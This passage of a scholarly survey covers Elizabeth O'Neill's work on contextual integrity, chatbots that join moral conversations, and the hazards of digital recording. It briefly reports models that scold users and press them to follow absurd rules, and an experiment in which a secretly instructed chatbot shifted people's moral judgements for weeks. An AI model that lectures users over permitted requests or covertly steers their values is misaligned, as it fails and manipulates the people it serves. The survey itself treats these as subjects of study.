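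The evaluator first determines whether the technology is likely to disturb entrenched norms, within one context or across several. If it is, there is a prima facie violation of contextual integrity. She then works out how the change would affect people's individual and shared ends. The violation is genuine if the disturbed norm served shared ends, but not if it hindered them. Finally, she decides whether a genuine violation is a problem, which depends on whether she endorses the society's shared ends. She may bring in ethical principles that the society does not accept.

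O'Neill notes that evaluating social media sites requires looking at the norms of several contexts. Suppose a nurse complains about her hospital to friends online and her manager reads the post. This breaks the norm that what people tell their friends does not reach their employers. That norm lets friends speak frankly, which most friends want, so the violation is genuine. The post also breaks a norm that staff keep criticism of the hospital inside it. If that norm had been hiding dangerous understaffing, it was working against an end that nurses and patients share, and breaking it is a violation only at first sight. An evaluator who values both frankness and safe hospitals would object to the first effect of the site and welcome the second, but would still have to weigh the two to reach a verdict on the site as a whole.

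### Caution about norms nobody understands

The procedure favours leaving norms alone. O'Neill appeals to G. K. Chesterton's parable of a reformer who finds a fence across a road and sees no use for it. The reformer should not remove the fence until he knows why someone put it there. Similarly, a norm we do not understand may have lasted because it serves shared ends, so we should be careful about changing it.

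Changing an old norm calls for more caution, because other practices have probably come to depend on it and society has had time to deal with its side effects. Less caution is needed when we understand what the norm does, or when conditions have changed a lot since it arose. Age can be misleading, though. Many people consider the nuclear family and single-crop farming traditional, but O'Neill thinks they are in some sense not very old. The internet is recent, but so much may now depend on it that we should still be careful in changing it.

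A norm's age thus serves as a proxy for knowing what the norm does, much as a belief's origins served as a proxy in her 2015 methodological rule.

### The exchange with van de Poel

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft and one of the applicants for the ESDiT grant, published the first challenge to O'Neill's proposal in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (2022). Both declare their shared membership of the programme as a competing interest. Van de Poel welcomes the proposal because philosophers who studied moral revolutions had not yet developed frameworks for judging them, but he doubts that it can detect every morally important effect of a technology. O'Neill replied in *Balancing Caution and the Need for Change* (2023).

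Van de Poel's first example is the coal plant. When some energy technologies arrived, they either fitted existing norms or fell outside them, so they violated no norms even though they damaged the environment. O'Neill accepts this, but answers that in the last step an evaluator can still invoke the inherent value of nature, even in a society that cares only about industry and wealth. The evaluator can then object to the plant, but contextual integrity contributes nothing to that verdict. O'Neill could also have argued that climate change threatens people's wealth and survival, so an evaluator who foresaw it would have found harm to shared ends before reaching the last step. However, few people foresaw climate change when the plants were built.

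Technologies can also strengthen the powerful without breaking any norm. O'Neill replies that her evaluator examines the effects on individual and shared ends even when every norm is intact. The evaluator may also find that the society had little integrity to begin with, because its norms advanced shared ends badly, and recommend more egalitarian norms. Her version therefore has an advantage over the standard procedure for privacy described in PrivaCI's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, which ends the analysis if an information flow conforms to existing norms. Her answer is weaker when a majority benefits from an injustice, such as the exclusion of a minority. The harm then shows up in the minority's individual ends, and the evaluator must decide how much those count.

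Van de Poel's third worry is that social media blur the boundaries between friendship, work and public debate, so that people no longer know which norms apply. He thinks we may need new norms, and that we have to ask whether we want technology to blur these boundaries at all. Nissenbaum had recognised similar difficulties. In *The 2nd Symposium on Applications of Contextual Integrity* (Taft, 2019), she and four co-authors named three cases her theory might not handle sufficiently: bad norms, conflicts between overlapping contexts, and norms that do not exist yet. O'Neill answers that one context can contain others, and that a whole society can count as a context. If blurring two smaller contexts undermines shared ends, the society's integrity suffers. The evaluator could then tell that something has gone wrong, but not which new norm to adopt.

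Van de Poel and O'Neill are closer on conservatism than they first appear. Van de Poel has some sympathy for a precautionary approach, but thinks that changing norms too slowly is the greater danger with climate change. O'Neill says her approach is conservative in only two ways. It calls for care with deeply rooted norms, especially those we understand poorly, and it relies on the ends the evaluator already has, which she thinks all rational decision-making must do. Neither is a reason to return to old values for their own sake. She also thinks people usually have some reason to look for improvements. For example, people who wished that no one died in pregnancy or childbirth have always had a reason to consider what might prevent these deaths, even in the millennia when they could do little.

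Her method could favour even a radical change, such as the use of artificial wombs. Artificial wombs would disturb the norm that women have a special role in raising children, and they might weaken the bond that forms during pregnancy. But an evaluator could find that the norm hinders equality, that parents and children can bond in other ways, and that the technology would make both much healthier. Artificial wombs would then increase contextual integrity, even though they would replace one of the oldest human practices.

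This does not fully answer van de Poel, who also points out that norms can last because they suit the powerful, in which case a norm's age may show only who has held power. O'Neill's procedure can expose such a norm once someone has investigated it, but until then the presumption protects the norm while it continues to harm people. Ignoring existing norms also carries risks. In *Technology as uncharted territory*, Mussgnug (2024) uses contextual integrity to warn that people who develop and deploy AI often disregard the norms of the settings where it is used.

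Van de Poel's remaining objection is that the notion of "ends" is too broad to be useful. It seems to treat all evaluative attitudes equally, although some are mistaken and others matter less. He suggests asking instead whether a technology supports important human capabilities, as Martha Nussbaum and Ingrid Robeyns do in judging well-being. O'Neill does not address this directly in her reply. Her evaluator can reject a society's ends, but only by appealing to the evaluator's own, and nothing in the procedure corrects an evaluator whose values are bad, just as nothing corrected the racist John's values when an ethics assistant served them.

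### Can anyone judge a disruptive technology in advance?

In *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology*, Prégent (2025) cites both of O'Neill's articles as examples of the growing use of contextual integrity (CI) to assess new technologies. Prégent argues that CI can be used to assess the most disruptive technologies only in retrospect, and that using it earlier could make technologies that threaten privacy look legitimate.

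To judge whether companies should track people's web searches, Nissenbaum compared the web with libraries, which keep readers' searches confidential. Prégent objects that library norms have authority because they developed in libraries, so they have none when borrowed for the web. She also argues that someone must decide which norm should prevail, and that this judgement is subjective.

She targets the original account of privacy, and her argument about borrowing applies less to O'Neill's version. O'Neill's evaluator can leave out the library and ask how tracking would affect people's ends, such as reading about an illness without anyone knowing. The charge of subjectivity is harder to avoid, because O'Neill openly makes the evaluator's ends the final standard, so two careful people with different values could follow every step and disagree.

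The worry about timing is the most serious for a theory of moral revolutions, because a revolution can change the ends by which people judge it. In the 1950s, someone who shared the prevailing view of chastity might well have concluded that the pill threatened important shared ends. Many people who grew up after the sexual revolution would reach the opposite conclusion using the same reasoning.

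## Chatbots and recordings in moral life: the work since 2023

O'Neill's 2022 chapter discussed an ethics assistant, software that people would choose to consult. After ChatGPT came out, she turned to moral language that people encounter without asking for it. In May 2023 Eindhoven University of Technology announced that the Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research had given her a one-year grant for a project called "When Computers Join the Moral Conversation". The announcement, *XS grant for Elizabeth O'Neill*, predicts that unless someone acts, people will routinely meet computers that seem to praise and blame people, say what is right and wrong, give orders, scold and show moral feelings. Such encounters could profoundly influence human values.

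The grant scheme pays for quick tests of risky ideas, and O'Neill promised only a preliminary list of the roles that computers already play and that urgently need ethical scrutiny, along with some first recommendations. The project ran from September 2023 to August 2024. She used the same title for a four-page essay, *When Computers Join the Moral Conversation* (2023), in an anthology from AI100, Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI and its effects on society. The anthology seems to have grown out of a competition for early-career researchers, with essays of at most 1,000 words due by 31 March 2023. If so, she wrote the essay before the project began.

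O'Neill made the question more precise during her fellowship at ZEPP in Munich. According to ZEPP's *Elizabeth O'Neill, PhD*, she aimed to characterise important classes of "moral conversational tasks", the things that chatbots already do with moral language, and to recommend which of them chatbots should be permitted to perform. The centre gives no dates for her stay and names no resulting publication, and PhilPeople lists no paper by her on the subject. In June 2025 she gave a talk in Eindhoven called "Artificial moral discourse and the future of human morality", according to *SPT 2025 in Eindhoven*, a conference report from IEAI, an AI ethics institute in Munich. The topic fits the fellowship, but public sources do not connect the two.

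Her classification is therefore not public, though it is easy to see why she would want one. A user can assess a chatbot's reasons for telling a friend the truth without caring where they came from, but if the chatbot blames him for having lied, he may well ask whether it has the standing to blame anyone. Apologies raise the same difficulty. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, because a real apology takes an agent with capacities that chatbots lack. The boundaries between tasks are also blurred. A chatbot asked about a family quarrel will often answer in the imperative, so its advice starts to sound like a command.

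Even if Magnus and colleagues are right, it could still be acceptable for chatbots to produce the words of an apology in some cases. A rote apology for a wrong train time does no harm, but the same words after bad medical advice might leave a patient feeling that someone has taken responsibility when nobody has. Anyone recommending what to permit would have to consider these effects as well as what chatbots can sincerely do.

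### What tests of moral advice leave out

Most researchers have instead asked how good the models' moral judgement is. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that report tests of it. They classify the tests by the problems put to the model (datasets), what it has to do with them (behaviours) and how the researchers score the result (metrics). In all but one of the papers, the researchers asked the model for a verdict. They also asked for a justification in only 33. In 13 they tested whether users could steer the model towards a different moral outlook, and in 3 whether it could identify when it needed more information. In 52 papers the researchers compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer, often from crowd workers. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems, so there is usually no single right answer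 to compare with.

Their main finding is that nearly all the tests use cases in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts. They liken this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. By their count, only one paper made the model find the relevant facts in a raw stream of information. In the case of Flora's lunch with her grandmother, a typical test would state that the grandmother lovingly cooked a chicken and that Flora has doubts about eating meat, and then ask what Flora should do. In real life, Flora might only ask for help writing a polite message to cancel lunch, and a good adviser would have to notice that there was a moral question.

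Lazar, who co-wrote the survey, nonetheless judges in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. He invites doubters to put any moral problem to a leading model, but this test has the weakness the survey identified, because the person asking has already spotted the problem. His other evidence is better because it concerns how models decide which of millions of users' requests to answer and which to deflect, when the requests don't come with the moral problems already labelled.

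If Lazar is right, chatbots already have one feature of the artificial ethicist that O'Neill imagined in 2018. But good reasoning does not settle which roles a chatbot should have. Lazar also reports that models trained to follow their own rules press users to follow rules too, including absurd or unjust ones. An employee who wants to get around an unfair rule at work may be scolded instead of helped. Scolding is one of the tasks in O'Neill's grant proposal. A test that only collects verdicts on dilemmas would not show how often models scold users.

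### A chatbot that changed people's judgements

Psychologists can test O'Neill's claim that such conversations could influence human values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the initial rating was above five and for severity if it was below. Forty-seven participants came back about two weeks later.

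| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for severity (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Opinions about punishment changed less consistently. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them. This evidence is indirect, since a person can notice such an attempt and still rate the chatbot as likeable.

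The initial rating determined the direction of persuasion, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time, so high ratings might have fallen and low ones risen even without any argument. The neutral cases started near the middle and would not have shown this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

Nobody in the experiment had asked for moral advice, and chatbots do not normally have instructions to argue against whatever the user thinks. The result supports O'Neill's concern by showing that a chatbot can shift moral judgements for weeks if someone sets it up to do so. It helps less with her question about what to permit, because the experiment did not restrict how the chatbot argued. She would learn more from an experiment comparing a chatbot that states verdicts, one that praises and blames, and one that only asks questions.

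### The ethics assistant after ChatGPT

In 2022, O'Neill and colleagues thought the most feasible ethics assistant was a recommender system that had learned its user's values, and they doubted that it could give reasons for its advice. Chatbots have since made both assumptions outdated. They readily give reasons, and people ask these general-purpose products moral questions. A chatbot also starts from the conduct its developer trained it towards, rather than from the user's values, and the user can only steer it from there. In this respect, today's chatbots are closer to the artificial ethicist of the Veni project than to the assistant in the 2022 chapter.

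The chapter's three problems (moral data, outside influence and deference) have outlasted the technology it described. At the Eindhoven conference, in the same session as O'Neill, Franziska Poszler presented interviews with thirteen experts on chatbots as moral advisers. According to IEAI, the benefits included anonymity, which is especially valuable for matters people are ashamed of. But users would least like an employer to read these conversations, and a chatbot is anonymous only in that no human is listening at the time. If the company running the chatbot keeps the conversation under the user's name, it holds far more revealing moral data than nine numerical weights.

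The Hong Kong experiment is relevant to outside influence because whoever wrote the chatbot's instructions chose the direction in which people's judgements moved. Deference is a smaller problem when a chatbot offers reasons that the user can assess. However, none of the 69 papers in the survey tested whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that led to its verdict. If they are not, they are a poor guide to what the model will recommend in similar cases, and a user who trusts it because she liked its reasons may be mistaken.

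### Cameras as wormholes

Someone who confides in a chatbot knows she is using one, but cameras and microphones may record people without their knowledge. O'Neill had already written about such devices in *Digital wormholes* (O'Neill, 2021), an opinion column published online in October 2021 and in a journal issue in 2023. She compares them to small wormholes because they send copies of a person's image and voice to another place and time. The person often cannot tell whether a device is on, what it picks up or where the copies will end up. A copy might reach her cousins tomorrow or her employer next year, and someone might alter it first.

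O'Neill draws on Nissenbaum's observation that people could traditionally tell when someone was watching them, and could usually watch back. We detect another person's gaze unconsciously, and our unflattering words for people who watch in secret reflect norms against doing so. Neither these instincts nor these norms protect us from a camera on a lamp-post. Under general contextual integrity, published the following year, an evaluator would examine entrenched norms of this kind. Dormandy argues similarly in *Digital whiplash* that human cognition suits an analogue world and that digital surveillance gives us few perceptible signs, if any.

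O'Neill's remedy is an "epistemic balancing principle". Anyone near a sensor that can collect information about identifiable people should be able to see at once whether it is on, how far it reaches and what kind of data it collects. They should also be able to find out easily what the data are for and whether they will be destroyed. For laptops and phones, part of the solution is a plastic slider over the lens. Indicator lights are less trustworthy. In 2020 Apple assured MacBook owners that they would always know when the camera was on, but people have repeatedly activated device cameras without turning on the light.

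Sliders don't protect people from microphones, heat sensors or hidden cameras. For these, O'Neill thinks society may have to rely on laws and norms, including severe punishments for people who make or send non-consensual pornography. A slider also mainly protects the device's owner. A neighbour who walks past a doorbell camera may see that the lens is open, but he cannot close it. Under O'Neill's principle, he could find out what the owner intends to do with the footage, though a hacker could still send it somewhere else.

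### Three hazards of being recorded

"Digital recording and the hazards of unbounded moralized judgment", a 16-page article in *Technology in Society* (2025), examines how recordings affect the people in them. The abstract on PhilPeople uses "we", which suggests that O'Neill had a co-author, but neither that page nor a short review by the Canadian blogger Stephen Downes (2025) names one. According to Downes, the three hazards are unending and unbounded moral judgement, "tarnished reputational connotations" and tarnished self-perception. They arise because recordings are easy to access, accurate in detail and open to manipulation. O'Neill concludes that "almost every person has reason to avoid subjection to digital recording whenever possible".

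These features could lead to each hazard. Suppose, for example, that a teacher loses his temper and shouts at a pupil, and another pupil films twenty seconds of it. Without the film, the people in the room would judge him, some would hear his explanation, and their memories would fade. For as long as copies of the film exist, any number of strangers can judge him as if they had been there, some by standards that nobody held when he shouted. Later viewers may not be kinder. Medeiros, in *Introduction*, describes a talk-show host who assumed that society would become more accepting of embarrassing old photographs like hers, but who thought eleven years later that it was more judgemental than ever.

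The teacher's reputation can suffer even among people who never reach a verdict, if they think of shouting whenever they hear his name. O'Neill's early work on disgust, which tends to linger even after people learn it is unwarranted, suggests why a correction might not help. If reputations work the same way, a faked clip could harm him even among people who know it is fake. A real clip may also change how he sees himself. He remembers the provocation and his apology, but the film shows only the shouting and seems more objective than his memory. After watching it enough times, he may come to believe he is someone who shouts.

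Downes finds the article well argued but thinks it is too late to act on it, because someone can attack a person's image with any amount of recording, or even none, so avoiding some recordings protects no one. This is convincing about fakes, since a forger can work from a photograph on the school's website, but much less convincing about genuine recordings. If nobody had filmed the teacher's outburst, nobody could replay it, and if someone faked an outburst, he could truthfully deny it and call the pupils as witnesses. A fake is also less likely to change his view of himself, because he knows he did not do it. He therefore still gains something by staying off camera, though less than he would have before fakes became easy to make.

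A more serious difficulty for O'Neill's advice is that people can avoid a camera only if they know it is there, and she had argued in her own column that they often don't. The words "whenever possible" allow for this, but they also mean individuals can do little by themselves until camera makers and owners give them better notice.

Recordings also provide evidence of wrongdoing. If the teacher regularly humiliates pupils, the clip may finally make the head teacher believe them. O'Neill's conclusion is compatible with this, because other reasons can outweigh a reason to avoid recording. A bullied pupil may well want the lesson recorded, and the teacher's wish to avoid this does not oblige anyone to stop recording.

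A harder problem to avoid is that the clip's accuracy and ease of sharing make it useful as evidence but also expose the teacher to endless judgement. The school could limit the harm by showing the clip only to the people deciding the case and deleting it afterwards. But if the school ignores the complaint, the pupils may have to publish the clip before anyone will act, and by then the teacher may be able to dismiss it as a fake.
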